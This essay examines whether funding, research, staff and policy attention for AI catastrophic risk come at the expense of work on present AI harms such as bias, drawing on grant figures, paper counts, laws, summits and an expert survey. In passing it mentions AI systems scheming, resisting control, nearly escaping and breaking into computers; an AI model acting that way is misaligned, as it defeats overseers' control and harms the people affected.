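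Foundations can take months to decide on a grant, so Ford may have approved some of these before the warnings. A slower decline in funding should have shown up by now, but the money has kept growing. In 2025 ten foundations, including Ford and MacArthur, formed a coalition called Humanity AI and promised $500 million over five years. According to the MacArthur Foundation's *Humanity AI Commits $500 Million to Build a People-Centered Future for AI*, the money is for democracy, education, culture, work and security, with driverless cars and automated credit decisions given as examples under security. The Ford Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants* lists the first recipients from the coalition's pooled fund. DAIR, the AI Now Institute and the Partnership on AI each received $500,000. In September, Humanity AI (2026) invited applications for another $10 million.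 The foundations will also spend through their own programmes, so it is hard to tell how much of the $500 million they would have given anyway.

Money for preventing AI catastrophes has grown much faster. The largest donor is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, funded mostly by Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* reports that it committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and training new people in 2024, and $351 million in 2025. It committed another $352 million in August 2026. Longview Philanthropy, which advises wealthy donors, says in *Join 2000 people donating through the ECF* that it directed over $50 million in 2025 to work on AI, nuclear weapons and other catastrophic risks. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, a digest for grant seekers, gives figures for other donors,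 though some are guesses.

The OpenAI Foundation, a non-profit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, appears twice in the table because it pays for two very different kinds of work. Its *Supporting Communities* (2026) describes the second, the People-First AI Fund.

| Donor | What the money is for | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | Technical AI safety, security, training | $351 million | Over $1 billion expected |
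| Longview Philanthropy | AI and other catastrophic risks | Over $50 million | About $350 million for AI safety (*Bulletin* estimate) |
| OpenAI Foundation, "AI resilience" | Biosecurity, cybersecurity, model safety, effects on young people | Nothing | About $250 million (*Bulletin* estimate) |
| OpenAI Foundation, People-First AI Fund | Community services, arts, local journalism | $50 million fund launched | $50 million |
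| Macroscopic | AI misuse, welfare of AI systems, cooperation between them | About $30 million (*Bulletin* estimate) | $100 million planned |
| Humanity AI | Democracy, education, culture, work, security | $500 million promised over five years | $100 million a year on average |

None of Humanity AI's ten foundations is among the eleven AI safety funders that the *Bulletin* lists. The safety funders overlap far more with one another. For example, Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, pays for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, and both he and Moskovitz are backing a new fund called Lightcone Commons. In 2018 Krakovna described two growing pies with little overlap, which still describes the donors fairly well, though one pie is now much bigger.

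Coefficient Giving alone expects to commit at least twice as much in one year as Humanity AI has promised over five. Anyone who still argues that philanthropists neglect extinction risk compared with present harms therefore needs more recent evidence than how philanthropists gave a decade ago. But governments, universities and civil rights groups also pay for work on present harms, so these figures don't show which problem is more neglected overall.

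Tuna and Moskovitz's other large causes, which are malaria, farm animals, pandemics and the cost of housing, are more likely to have lost funding than work on bias or surveillance. People who work on present harms might still see the funding gap itself as displacement.

The two camps may compete more directly for new donors, who haven't yet chosen a cause, than they did for earlier ones. Coefficient Giving is preparing for a wave of new philanthropy, partly from fortunes made in the AI boom, and Humanity AI is also looking for more funders. Someone who has just become rich from shares in an AI company could give to either. The OpenAI Foundation, an early example of a new donor, chose both kinds of cause, though its community fund mostly helps charities explore uses of AI rather than protect people from it.

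### Has one field shrunk?

In *Whose Safety?*, Silva (2026) used language models to sort 69,290 papers from ten AI conferences between 2020 and 2025. Safety papers rose from 34 to 1,282, or from 0.5 to 6.4 per cent of the total. Papers on ethics (harms to people and groups, such as discrimination and loss of privacy) rose from 318 to 1,213. Together the two grew from about 5 to 12 per cent of all papers, so safety gained its share from the rest of AI research rather than from ethics.

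At the large general conferences, where most researchers want to publish, the share of ethics papers fell to 4.2 per cent in 2025, while the share of safety papers reached 6.4 per cent. Safety may have mildly displaced ethics, but the ethics share would also have fallen if the number of ethics papers grew steadily while the conferences grew faster.

Silva objects that safety has become the dominant way of judging AI but ignores racism. Of 2,182 safety papers, eight mentioned race and none named Black communities. These numbers are low partly because Silva's categories put most work on social bias under ethics. But papers focused on race stayed at 5 to 7 per cent of ethics research throughout, so the boom in safety research did not crowd them out or obviously benefit them.

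The boom also wasn't mainly about extinction. Almost three-quarters of the safety papers dealt with interpretability, attacking models to find their weaknesses, or training them to behave as intended. Only 28 were about controlling AI systems that might resist, detecting scheming, testing for dangerous capabilities or preventing biological attacks. Researchers who fear extinction publish much of their work outside conferences, so the true number is higher. Still, a count of "safety" papers is a poor measure of the effort to prevent extinction, and companies have commercial reasons to want most of the other research it includes.

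### Who works with whom

If the same researchers worked on both AI safety and AI ethics, more work on one would usually mean less on the other. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, tested how separate the two groups of researchers are. They used keywords and then a language model to pick out 6,442 papers on safety or ethics from 102,329 papers at twelve conferences. They classed authors as safety, ethics or mixed by the keywords in their papers, and mapped who had written papers together among the 4,564 authors with at least two papers.

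The study's main measure is homophily, the share of links that join two people of the same kind, which was 83.1 per cent. Within five links, 16.9 per cent of the possible pairs of a safety researcher and an ethics researcher were connected. Shuffling the researchers' safety and ethics labels at random raised this to 21.5 per cent.

They conclude that contact between the fields depends on a few go-betweens, because the best-connected 1 per cent of authors lay on 58 per cent of the shortest routes between the two groups. But the figure was still 52.9 per cent when the labels were shuffled, so most of the dependence comes from a few researchers writing papers with a great many others.

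The separation between AI safety and AI ethics suggests that safety groups seldom hire experienced researchers from ethics groups, so the two rarely compete directly for them. But it also means the fields share few projects. That is discouraging for anyone who hopes methods such as interpretability will serve both causes, since someone has to introduce them to the other field. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) found that 95.4 per cent of 3,555 papers did not engage substantially with the other field, and only 59 seriously tried to connect the two. It calls the 95.4 per cent "disengaged", which is a little harsh, because a paper on a narrow technical problem may have no reason to discuss the other field.

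Campaigners have found it easier to work together. The Pro-Human AI Coalition has more than 50 member organisations and wants AI to be "safe, democratized, and fair". Its co-founders include Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, which published the pause letter, and Frank McCourt of Project Liberty, which campaigns for people to control their own data online.

Co-authorship is limited evidence about staffing because it shows who has worked together, not who could have done either job. Two students might leave the same course, join different camps and never write a paper together, although each could have joined the other camp. Roytburg and Miller also classed 51 per cent of the authors in their network as mixed. Some may have received that label because of a single stray keyword, but others have presumably worked on both subjects and could choose between them again.

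### Where new staff come from

There is little evidence about newcomers, and most of it comes from the safety side. One of the best-known training programmes, ML Alignment & Theory Scholars (MATS), began with five fellows and now takes around 100 at a time. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) cites the programme's report that over 80 per cent of its alumni work full-time in AI safety and security. The figure doesn't show what they would have done without MATS. Many of them could have become ordinary software engineers, in which case the programme didn't draw them away from work on present harms.

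MATS admits only 4 to 7 per cent of applicants, so the field can't be short of people who want to join, but it lacks people who can already do the work or supervise others. *How much technical talent is there?* (2026) calls technical talent the bottleneck for safety research and looks for it among the staff of IT consulting firms. Recruits from these firms would leave commercial projects rather than research on discrimination.

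Senior people seem to move mostly within AI safety. *Pathways to AGI* (2026) finds that researchers who leave OpenAI for Anthropic or for new ventures tend to be those concerned with safety. Coefficient Giving complains that it has to compete for staff with AI companies, where a safety researcher can earn millions of dollars a year. It also encourages company employees to leave and found their own organisations. These employers are competing for scarce staff, but they worry about the same risks.

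High pay at safety groups could still hurt groups such as DAIR and the AI Now Institute. Coefficient Giving supports larger budgets so that the groups it funds can offer "higher salaries to compete for top talent". A programmer who can test a model for dangerous abilities can often learn to test it for discrimination. If safety groups bid up salaries for such people, a $500,000 grant to DAIR or AI Now pays for fewer of them, even if no funder has cut anything and total funding for both camps keeps rising. Nobody appears to have measured this effect. It deserves more study than the question of whether Ford has abandoned its grantees, because Ford plainly hasn't.

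### One budget, one laboratory, one career

Ford and Coefficient Giving compete little because they have different donors and largely different grantees. Risks compete directly when one committee or one person has to choose between them. Coefficient Giving's CEO writes that it still faces "some zero-sum budget decisions" between its causes, although nearly all its funds have larger budgets in 2026 than in 2025.

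Coefficient Giving directed over $1 billion in 2025, at least 50% more than in 2024. The AI work described above accounted for $183 million of the increase, so spending on everything else must have grown by at least about $150 million. By a rough estimate, other causes would have received up to $100 million more if AI had only kept its 2024 share of the total. GiveWell, which recommends global health charities, still gained, because Coefficient Giving's board set aside new money for its recommendations in 2026.

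The funder Coefficient Giving says staff time is now the main limit on its work. A staff member who spends a month helping to set up a new safety organisation can't spend that month on another proposal, even if there is enough money for both.

The best evidence that research has shifted away from present harms comes from AI companies. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) examined 1,178 papers on safety and reliability that five leading companies and six American universities published between January 2020 and March 2025. The companies increasingly concentrated on testing models and aligning them with their makers' intentions before release. They gave less attention to bias, leaving the subject mostly to universities. Only 4 per cent of the companies' papers on generative AI dealt with areas such as medicine, finance, misinformation and persuasion,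 where products already in use could do serious harm.

Strauss and colleagues blame both commercial pressure and a philosophy that places the danger in the model itself and emphasises unlikely catastrophes. They don't separate the two causes, and commercial pressure alone could explain most of the pattern. Alignment research makes a chatbot more useful to customers, while a paper about the harm it does may help somebody sue the company. Companies have also been publishing less overall, so some research on bias may continue in private. Even so, in any one month a company's safety team has a fixed number of people and a fixed amount of computing power. If managers decide the next release needs more tests for biological weapons, the tests for discrimination may have to wait, regardless of foundations' budgets.

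Individual researchers are the least able to work on both causes. Someone who spends five years learning to interpret neural networks could later use those skills to audit a hiring system, but will have spent those years away from the lawyers, employers and job applicants who know how such systems go wrong. The two causes therefore compete for students choosing a doctorate, even if organizations working on one would never have hired the other's staff.

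## Whether laws and public bodies have to choose

A legislature can cover both discrimination and biological weapons in the same law, so in principle it rarely has to choose between them. In practice, it has limited time for debates and votes, and the agency that enforces the law has limited staff. Since 2023, governments have sometimes addressed several AI risks together and sometimes kept a few and dropped the rest. A government may drop a risk because it dislikes the subject, gives in to lobbying, or believes another body already deals with it, rather than because it cares more about another risk.

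### Washington and Sacramento

President Biden's broad executive order of October 2023 addressed present harms and also required developers of the most powerful models to report their safety test results to the government. Joy Buolamwini, who complained that same month that talk of hypothetical existential harms diverts legislators' attention, called the order "quite comprehensive".

A president can easily combine concerns in an executive order, because it needs no votes in Congress and adding one section doesn't require removing another. Such an order is also easy to undo. Donald Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office in January 2025, which ended both the section on bias and the one on dangerous models.

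In the second half of 2023, members of Congress also introduced bills on present harms, such as deepfakes, privacy violations, abuses of workers' rights and election interference. Introducing a bill is easy, so the laws that pass are better evidence of Congress's priorities. In May 2025 Trump signed the Take It Down Act, which makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including images made with AI. More than a year later, Congress was still drafting bills on catastrophic risk.

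In 2024, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed the deepfake bills, which address present harms, and vetoed the bill on catastrophic risk. A governor decides on each bill separately, so he could have signed them all. According to Swoboda and colleagues, he feared that the vetoed bill would burden the state's AI companies and slow innovation. He also objected that it covered only the largest models, when smaller, specialised ones could be just as disruptive.

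A year later, Newsom signed SB 53, a law on the most advanced models. It covers risks of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Large developers must publish a framework describing how they will manage such risks, including those from models they use only internally. The state can fine a company up to $1 million each time it breaks its own framework, but Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) note in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* that it remains unclear what counts as a violation.

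That autumn Newsom also signed a law requiring operators of companion chatbots to have a procedure for responding to users who talk about suicide. He vetoed a stricter bill on children's use of chatbots, and another that would have limited employers' use of software to discipline and dismiss workers, because he considered both too broad. Over the two years, people worried about either kind of risk saw some bills pass and others fail. The bills that failed would generally have restricted companies more than the ones that passed. SB 53, for example, mostly requires disclosure, whereas the bill Newsom vetoed in 2024 would have required developers to be able to shut their models down completely. The cost to industry explains his choices better than competition between risks does.

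### What the British institute stopped studying

The British government founded its AI Safety Institute in 2023 to test advanced models. In February 2025 the government renamed it the AI Security Institute and announced that it "will not focus on bias or freedom of speech". Transformer's *The AI Security era has begun* reports that the institute's website no longer mentioned the risk that AI might create "unequal outcomes" or harm individual welfare. "Societal impacts" became "societal resilience", and public accountability disappeared as a reason for testing models.

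Chemical and biological weapons and cyberattacks stayed in the institute's remit. So did loss of control, since the institute's chair, Ian Hogarth, said it still took seriously the problem of overseeing and controlling "AGI-like systems". Fraud and child sexual abuse, to which AI already contributes, also stayed, so this is not a clear case of catastrophic risk pushing out present harms. The government kept the harms that involve crimes or attacks and dropped those that involve unfairness.

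Transformer mainly blames Trump's election, calling the new name the British government's attempt to please him. The timing supports this. The institute had considered both bias and catastrophe since 2023, when warnings about extinction were at their height, and it dropped bias only after a government hostile to the subject took office in Washington. Transformer also welcomed the change, because it thought work on bias was important but politically hopeless for now. So some people who worried about catastrophe were glad that the institute dropped bias, but that doesn't mean they caused the decision.

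British equality and data protection regulators can still act against discriminatory software, but they don't routinely test the most advanced models before release, so existing law only partly fills the gap left by the change. People who care about safety also had doubts. Center for AI Policy's *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* (2025) warned of a "potentially dangerous narrowing of focus", noting that "security" usually implies an adversary, while "safety" also covers faults that no adversary caused.

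A few months later, the US Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, dropped the word "safety" from the name of the American equivalent, which became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Carvao (2025) interprets this as a move towards speed and competitiveness and away from both long-term risk and public accountability, which would mean that neither concern gained at the other's expense.

### Europe's list of four risks

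The EU had to make a narrower choice about which risks the makers of the most capable general-purpose models must always assess. Its AI Act requires these companies to manage "systemic" risks, which are specific to the models' most advanced capabilities and could have a large effect across the EU, including on health, public security and fundamental rights. A company can show that it complies by signing a code of practice that the European Commission published in July 2025.

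The code names four risks that every signatory must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Early drafts also included large-scale discrimination. In March 2025 the third draft moved it to a list of risks that companies might consider, and civil society groups objected because the Act explicitly mentions fundamental rights. Under the final code, signatories must also look for other systemic risks, including risks to those rights, but they have more discretion over any they find.

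The best defence of the shorter list is that the Act covers discrimination elsewhere, in its separate rules for AI used in hiring, credit and other sensitive decisions. Those rules apply whatever model is behind the AI, because discrimination isn't specific to the most capable models. A small, old program can reject job applicants unfairly too. On this view, the EU gave up nothing, because it divided the work between two parts of one law.

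That defence depends on the other part of the law working, and in November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying the rules for these sensitive uses. Older laws against discrimination still apply, but a rejected applicant who relies on them may struggle to find out how the software made its decision. Checking each employer's use of a model also differs from checking the model once, because if thousands of employers build on the same biased model, only its developer may be able to fix the problem for all of them.

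Of these cases, the code best supports the distraction argument, because its drafters kept catastrophic risks on a short compulsory list and took discrimination off it. But every compulsory assessment costs companies money, and they were lobbying for a lighter code at the time, which can explain why the list got shorter. The legal definition helps explain why discrimination was removed rather than cyberattacks. The drafts alone don't show how much the drafters' own view of which risks mattered most contributed.

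### Four summits

Governments also have to choose among AI risks at international summits, since ministers meet for only a day or two. The focus of the main AI summits has changed a great deal since the first, at Bletchley Park in England.

| Summit | Theme | Catastrophic risks | Present harms and other social concerns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | Safety | Main subject of three of four discussions on risk | One discussion, on democracy, rights and fairness |
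| Seoul, May 2024 | Safety, innovation, inclusivity | Companies promised to publish safety frameworks | Part of the agenda, under inclusivity |
| Paris, February 2025 | Action | Missing from the declaration | Jobs, concentrated markets, linguistic diversity |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | Impact | Part of one of seven working groups, on safe and trusted AI | Spread across several groups, alongside economic development |

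The organisers of the Bletchley summit said they weren't trying to play down bias, misinformation or job losses, but thought national governments and existing international bodies could deal with those better. Swoboda and colleagues defend the choice by comparing it to climate summits, which concentrate on global warming and leave air pollution and habitat loss mostly to others. The comparison is reasonable for a hiring tool that one country can regulate, but it works less well for a chatbot that people use in a hundred countries, most of which have no power over the company that made it.

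The Paris summit reversed these priorities. In *The Paris AI Anti-Safety Summit*, Mowshowitz complains that the declaration covered market concentration and the job market but not catastrophic risk, or even the promises from earlier summits. According to Knott's *Paris AI Summit summary*, the physicist Max Tegmark, who leads the Future of Life Institute, objected that the declaration "completely ignores" the consensus reached at Bletchley.

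Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who had argued in 2019 for bringing the two groups of researchers together, wrote at the time that the Americans had insisted on leaving out existential risk, the environmental harm of AI and the United Nations. By this account, social concerns had not displaced extinction. The French hosts kept some language about inclusion, and the United States still refused to sign. Mowshowitz thinks the French were mainly interested in attracting investment and promoting Mistral, a French AI company.

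Tech Brew's *Lighter regulation was in vogue at the Paris AI Summit* (2025) reports that more than 60 countries backed the declaration, but Britain also declined to sign. The British government said the declaration lacked practical clarity on global governance and didn't deal adequately with national security. The American vice-president, JD Vance, told the summit he had come to talk about AI opportunity instead of AI safety, and warned that "excessive regulation" could cripple the industry (Adamson and Madhani, 2025). Campaigners on present harms didn't celebrate either. Kate Crawford had called fears of superintelligence a distraction in 2016, but she now put safety on the same side as the social concerns, describing a rupture between people who wanted expansion without guardrails and people who wanted protection for workers, sustainability and safety.

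### Did "ethics" make "safety" toxic?

Mowshowitz reverses the distraction argument. He claims that "safety" became politically toxic because people associated it with "ethics", so concern about bias reduced support for the effort to prevent extinction. Semafor's *The risks of expanding the definition of ‘AI safety’* gave a similar warning in March 2024. It asked readers to imagine that America's workplace safety agency also had to prevent discrimination, retrain people who had lost their jobs and reduce carbon emissions. It argued that putting everything under one name would expose work on nuclear and biological dangers to "toxic political discourse".

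Transformer describes how this might happen. A legislator who supports tests for biological weapons but dislikes rules on bias would vote for the tests in a separate bill, but might vote against a bill that combined the two. Transformer argues that Republicans were rejecting whole packages for this reason, and that the problem began before Trump's election.

Some of the evidence supports this. In 2024 the Republican platform promised to repeal Biden's order on the grounds that it hindered innovation and imposed "Radical Leftwing ideas". TIME noted that Vance, speaking in Paris, connected AI safety with social media companies' restrictions on free speech, a familiar Republican complaint. Dossier's *The 'AI Safety' Movement Is About Thought Control, Not Runaway Superintelligence* goes further, treating safety work as a way to build progressive ideology into machines.

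*AI Safety Can't Afford a Second Cause* (2026) extends the argument from laws to people. In its example, someone warns the world about an approaching asteroid but also keeps posting about zoning reform. Listeners start to wonder whether the asteroid is real and to treat it as one more political cause.

A law confined to catastrophe can also fail, which counts against this explanation. Newsom, a Democrat, vetoed one in 2024 on largely commercial grounds. Vance's main objections in Paris would also apply to such a law. He feared for the industry and suspected that large companies asked for safety rules to protect themselves from competitors.

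Separating the subjects hasn't stopped opponents from calling the warnings left-wing either. Jacob Coxon resigned in September 2026 over the risk of extinction, not bias. Johnston (2026), in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, describes a wave of posts soon afterwards that accused people who warn about AI of promoting left-wing or globalist agendas. He says industry insiders and political groups spread much of this material, though he accepts that the groups warning about AI are also well funded. Companies with enough at stake can attach an unpopular label to whatever their critics say.

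Writing from within the safety movement, garrison (2026) argues in *AI safety has been getting polarization wrong* that partisan support does less damage than people fear. A politician who takes up an already popular issue becomes more attractive, and the issue doesn't suffer. When Senator Bernie Sanders opposed Flock's surveillance cameras, many right-wing social media users said they disliked him but agreed. That is an anecdote, and people who reply to a post are not typical voters. But the YouGov surveys also support the argument. Between 2023 and 2026, liberals' fear that AI will end humanity grew while conservatives' fear hardly changed, so the issue became more partisan without losing its conservative supporters.

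Mowshowitz's claim is therefore plausible for Biden's order, where Republicans named the ideology they disliked, but it explains little about California. Some campaigners on present harms also have their own reasons to avoid the shared name "AI safety". Chen, policy director at the research institute Data & Society, advises people who care about real-world harms to resist it. He fears that using it will lead to a technical bureaucracy that never questions how much data companies take from people.

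### A common opponent

The two camps have cooperated most easily when someone threatened laws that both wanted. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on enforcing state laws about AI, as part of a budget bill. Congress had passed so few AI laws of its own that pre-empting (overriding) state laws would have left much of the field without rules. Child-safety campaigners would have lost state laws on chatbots and deepfakes, and people worried about extinction would have lost the chance of laws like SB 53.

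The ban made even some Republicans nervous about what might go wrong, according to Platformer's *How some Republicans changed their minds about AI safety*. In July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. Senators had many reasons, including states' rights and musicians' interests, so nobody can say how much the alliance achieved. But both groups wanted the ban removed, so neither had to give anything up to join the alliance.

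Agreeing on what should replace state laws is harder. An opponent can also split such an alliance by giving one side what it wants. In December 2025 Trump ordered his advisers to propose a federal law that would override many state AI laws but leave child-safety laws alone. If Congress passed such a law, child-safety groups would have less reason to keep opposing pre-emption, and defenders of SB 53 would have fewer allies.

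In June 2026, Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, proposed a different bargain in a draft House bill. It would require large developers to address and disclose "catastrophic" risks, according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. In return, states could not make or enforce laws "targeting the development of AI models" for three years. The 269-page draft would also require twice-yearly audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026).

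This came closer to a real trade-off between risks than anything in the 2025 fight, because it offered federal action on catastrophe in exchange for limiting state powers that protect consumers. Labour unions and consumer advocates opposed it, and House Democrats rejected it within hours. How much the unions and advocates stood to lose depends on what "targeting the development" means. The proposal might block state laws on what data a developer may train on but not those on how employers use hiring software.

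The draft didn't satisfy everyone who worries about catastrophe either. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that one safety group thought it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. In September, Senate negotiators were working on a version more likely to appeal to such groups. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a draft that would give companies a legal duty of care and let the federal government stop the release of unsafe models, while also overriding state AI laws. An advocate who thinks extinction is likely within a decade might accept that, but people who rely on state protection against discrimination or exploitative chatbots would then bear much of the loss.

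But the choice exists because legislators put both provisions in one bill. A federal inspector can audit a laboratory whether or not a state regulates chatbots, and companies that want fewer state laws benefit from combining them. If the groups could refuse together, they might get the audits without the freeze on state laws, or get nothing.

themayadecline (2026), in *I was Zohran’s campaign manager*, thinks they should work together on principle. The writer ran Zohran Mamdani's general election campaign for mayor of New York and now advises Guardrails Alliance, which campaigns on AI. Any law that seriously reduces existential risk will cut the companies' profits, the argument goes, and so will laws that stop AI from denying people health benefits or replacing workers without compensation. All these campaigns therefore face the same opponents. That is a good reason for an alliance, but lower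 profits don't by themselves make AI safer. A ban on chatbots in schools might cost a company some customers without changing how it trains its next model.

A law written for one kind of harm sometimes covers another. In October 2026 the US Federal Trade Commission confirmed that it had demanded documents from Anthropic and OpenAI, including some about safety incidents (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, 2026). The Commission used its existing power over unfair or deceptive business practices. If a company tells customers that its safeguards work and they don't, it may have deceived them, whether the result is a leaked password or an AI agent breaking into another company's computers.

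Consumer protection thus gave the government a way to investigate advanced AI while Congress was still debating drafts. Its reach is limited, because a company could take enormous risks with a model it uses only internally, without selling or promising anything to anyone. A long investigation of two AI companies could also take the Commission's lawyers away from other work, such as ordinary fraud cases, though there is no evidence so far that this has happened.

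### The lists that companies write

Many laws now rely on documents in which AI companies decide for themselves how to handle severe risks. SB 53 and the European code both require such a framework, so a company's choices may affect what regulators can enforce.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* says the company tracks a risk if it is plausible, measurable, severe, "net new", and either instantaneous or irremediable. "Severe" means the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Three categories met the criteria: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself. Discrimination in hiring would fail at least two of them, because it isn't new and a court can order compensation. The 2023 version also tracked persuasion, but OpenAI removed that category and said it would address persuasion through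 other policies, such as its rules for users.

A good argument for such a list is that engineers can test for only so many things before a release, so they should start with the harms they can't undo afterwards. However, the criteria fit sudden disasters better than slow ones. The gradual damage to public trust that worries Kasirzadeh is unlikely to qualify, since it is hard to measure and began before AI. A short list is also cheaper, so a company could adopt one for selfish reasons as well as good ones.

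Companies that leave out other harms to concentrate on catastrophe should at least address catastrophe well. Stelling and colleagues scored the frameworks of twelve companies against 65 criteria, many of them taken from aviation, nuclear power and finance. Anthropic scored highest with 34 per cent, Cohere lowest with 8, and the median was 18. Most companies scored close to zero on commitments to search for unknown risks, because they concentrated on categories they had already chosen, such as weapons and cyberattacks. Their plans for loss of control mostly described research they hoped to do. The scores measure what companies promise in writing, so some may do more in practice. But there is little sign in the documents that leaving out bias has made companies thorough about catastrophe. A company that adopted the best practice of its competitors on every criterion would score 54 per cent.

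Public bodies can sort risks without dropping any if they use different tools for different kinds. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), which Ó hÉigeartaigh co-led with two Chinese researchers, recommends sorting them by urgency and severity. Governments should respond fast to harms that are frequent and spread quickly, such as fraud, and contain the damage. They should monitor harms that build up slowly, such as effects on jobs and education, and adjust early. For harms that might be irreversible, they should require tests before release and keep the ability to shut systems down.

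Under this scheme, it makes sense to test new models for biological weapons risks before release and to deal with most fraud afterwards, provided that someone does deal with it. The report also assessed the readiness of 24 countries and found that fewer than 30 per cent had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. Officials need these arrangements both to notice new kinds of fraud and to learn when an AI agent has almost escaped.

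## Comparing unlike harms on one scale

Anyone who sorts AI risks by severity has to decide how bad a wrongful accusation of fraud is compared with a blackout, a rigged election or a death. In a formal comparison, analysts usually list the risks, define levels of severity that apply to every kind of harm, ask experts how likely each level is, combine the answers, and rank the results. Their choices at each step can change which risk ranks highest.

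### How 272 experts ranked 24 risks

In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) report a Delphi study, a kind of survey in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and then revise their answers. They recruited 272 specialists in AI risk from 37 countries, and 214 completed all three rounds, which ran from September to November 2025.

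The list of 24 risks came from MIT's AI Risk Repository, whose compilers had sorted 1,725 risks from 74 earlier frameworks. For each risk they knew about, experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm over the next five years: negligible, minor, substantial, severe and catastrophic. An expert who gave 15 points to "catastrophic" was estimating a 15 per cent chance of catastrophe. Experts did this for two scenarios, "business as usual", in which governments and companies take no new measures against AI risks, and "pragmatic mitigations", in which they make cost-effective efforts to reduce them.

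The researchers numbered the levels from 1 to 5 and averaged them to give each risk a severity score. The table shows the five risks that scored highest under business as usual. "Dangerous capabilities" are abilities, such as deception or weapons design, that could cause mass harm through misuse, accident or an AI system's own aims. "Competitive dynamics" are races that push developers to release unsafe systems.

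| Risk | Severity score | Chance of catastrophe by 2030 | Chance with mitigation | Experts naming it a top concern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 12% | 21.6% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% | 7% | Not in the top five |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 12% | 26.8% |
| Centralisation of power | 3.47 | 18.0% | 11% | 23.5% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | Between 5% and 10% | Not in the top five |

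The scores are so close that the order within the top five means very little. Under business as usual, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030. With mitigation, all 24 stayed above 5 per cent and five stayed above 10 per cent: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, centralisation of power, environmental harm, and inequality and unemployment.

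The last column comes from a separate question, in which every expert saw all 24 risks and chose up to three that worried them most. Disinformation campaigns (22.1 per cent) and the loss of a shared sense of reality (21.6 per cent) made the top five, while competitive dynamics and false information did not. If everyone had picked three risks at random, each risk would have received 12.5 per cent. The most frequently chosen risk received only about twice that.

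People's overreliance on AI ranked eighth by concern but twentieth by severity. Saeri and colleagues suggest that experts may have been swayed by vivid risks outside their own fields, or may have cared about things the severity scale doesn't capture. The second explanation is supported by a comment from one expert, who chose overreliance because the habit of deferring to machines grows unnoticed and is very hard to reverse. The severity scale mostly measures how large a harm is, and it grades reversibility only for environmental damage.

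### Causes, effects and the width of a category

Some of the 24 risks are harms, such as fraud and loss of privacy, while others are causes of harm, such as competitive dynamics, weak governance and lack of transparency. Suppose a company rushes to release a model that helps terrorists make a weapon. An expert could count the resulting deaths under competitive dynamics, weak governance, dangerous capabilities or weapons, or under all four.

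The experts handled overlap between risks differently. One gave governance failure a 40 per cent chance of catastrophe because it leads to other disasters. Another gave lack of transparency a low score because its bad effects belonged under other risks on the list. Both approaches are reasonable, but an average of the two is hard to interpret. Treating highly ranked risks as competing priorities can also be a mistake, since slowing a race between developers may be one of the best ways to prevent an attack.

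How broadly each category is defined also affects its ranking. The study has a single category for weapons and cyberattacks, from malware to biological weapons and military drones, but three for falsehood: AI systems that mislead by accident, deliberate disinformation, and the loss of a shared reality. If the researchers had merged just the last two, the combined category would probably have been the experts' top concern. It would have ranked above weapons and cyberattacks unless nearly four in five of the experts who chose loss of a shared reality had also chosen disinformation.

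A risk can also be left out because it falls outside an organisation's remit. The World Internet Conference excluded military uses of AI from its November 2026 report, so the report could not cover some of the weapons that Saeri's experts considered, however dangerous they were.

### A million deaths or $100 billion

The severity scale covers ten kinds of harm, including deaths, financial loss, damage to infrastructure, unequal treatment, loss of privacy and damage to democracy. An outcome counts as catastrophic if it kills more than a million people, costs at least $100 billion, or leads to something like a total surveillance state. The table compares the scale's levels for deaths with its levels for financial loss, using the conventional value of $10 million per life.

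| Level | Deaths | Value of those deaths | Financial loss at the same level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Substantial | 1 to 99 | $10 million to $990 million | $1 million to $100 million |
| Severe | 100 to 1 million | $1 billion to $10 trillion | $100 million to $10 billion |
| Catastrophic | Over 1 million | Over $10 trillion | $100 billion or more |

By this measure, a million deaths are a hundred times worse than a loss of $100 billion, yet each is just enough to count as catastrophic. The two thresholds would match if a life were worth $100,000. The thresholds in California's SB 53, 50 victims or $1 billion, imply $20 million per victim, and those in OpenAI's framework imply very roughly $100 million. Nobody intended these thresholds as prices for a life, but setting a separate threshold for each kind of harm can produce exchange rates that differ a thousandfold.

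Saeri and colleagues acknowledge the problem. They suggest, for instance, that permanent authoritarian rule might belong at the same level as 100 million deaths instead of one million. They first set the financial threshold for catastrophe at $10 billion, but raised it after six experts tested the survey, because some risks already caused more damage than that every year. The change left no level for losses between $10 billion and $100 billion.

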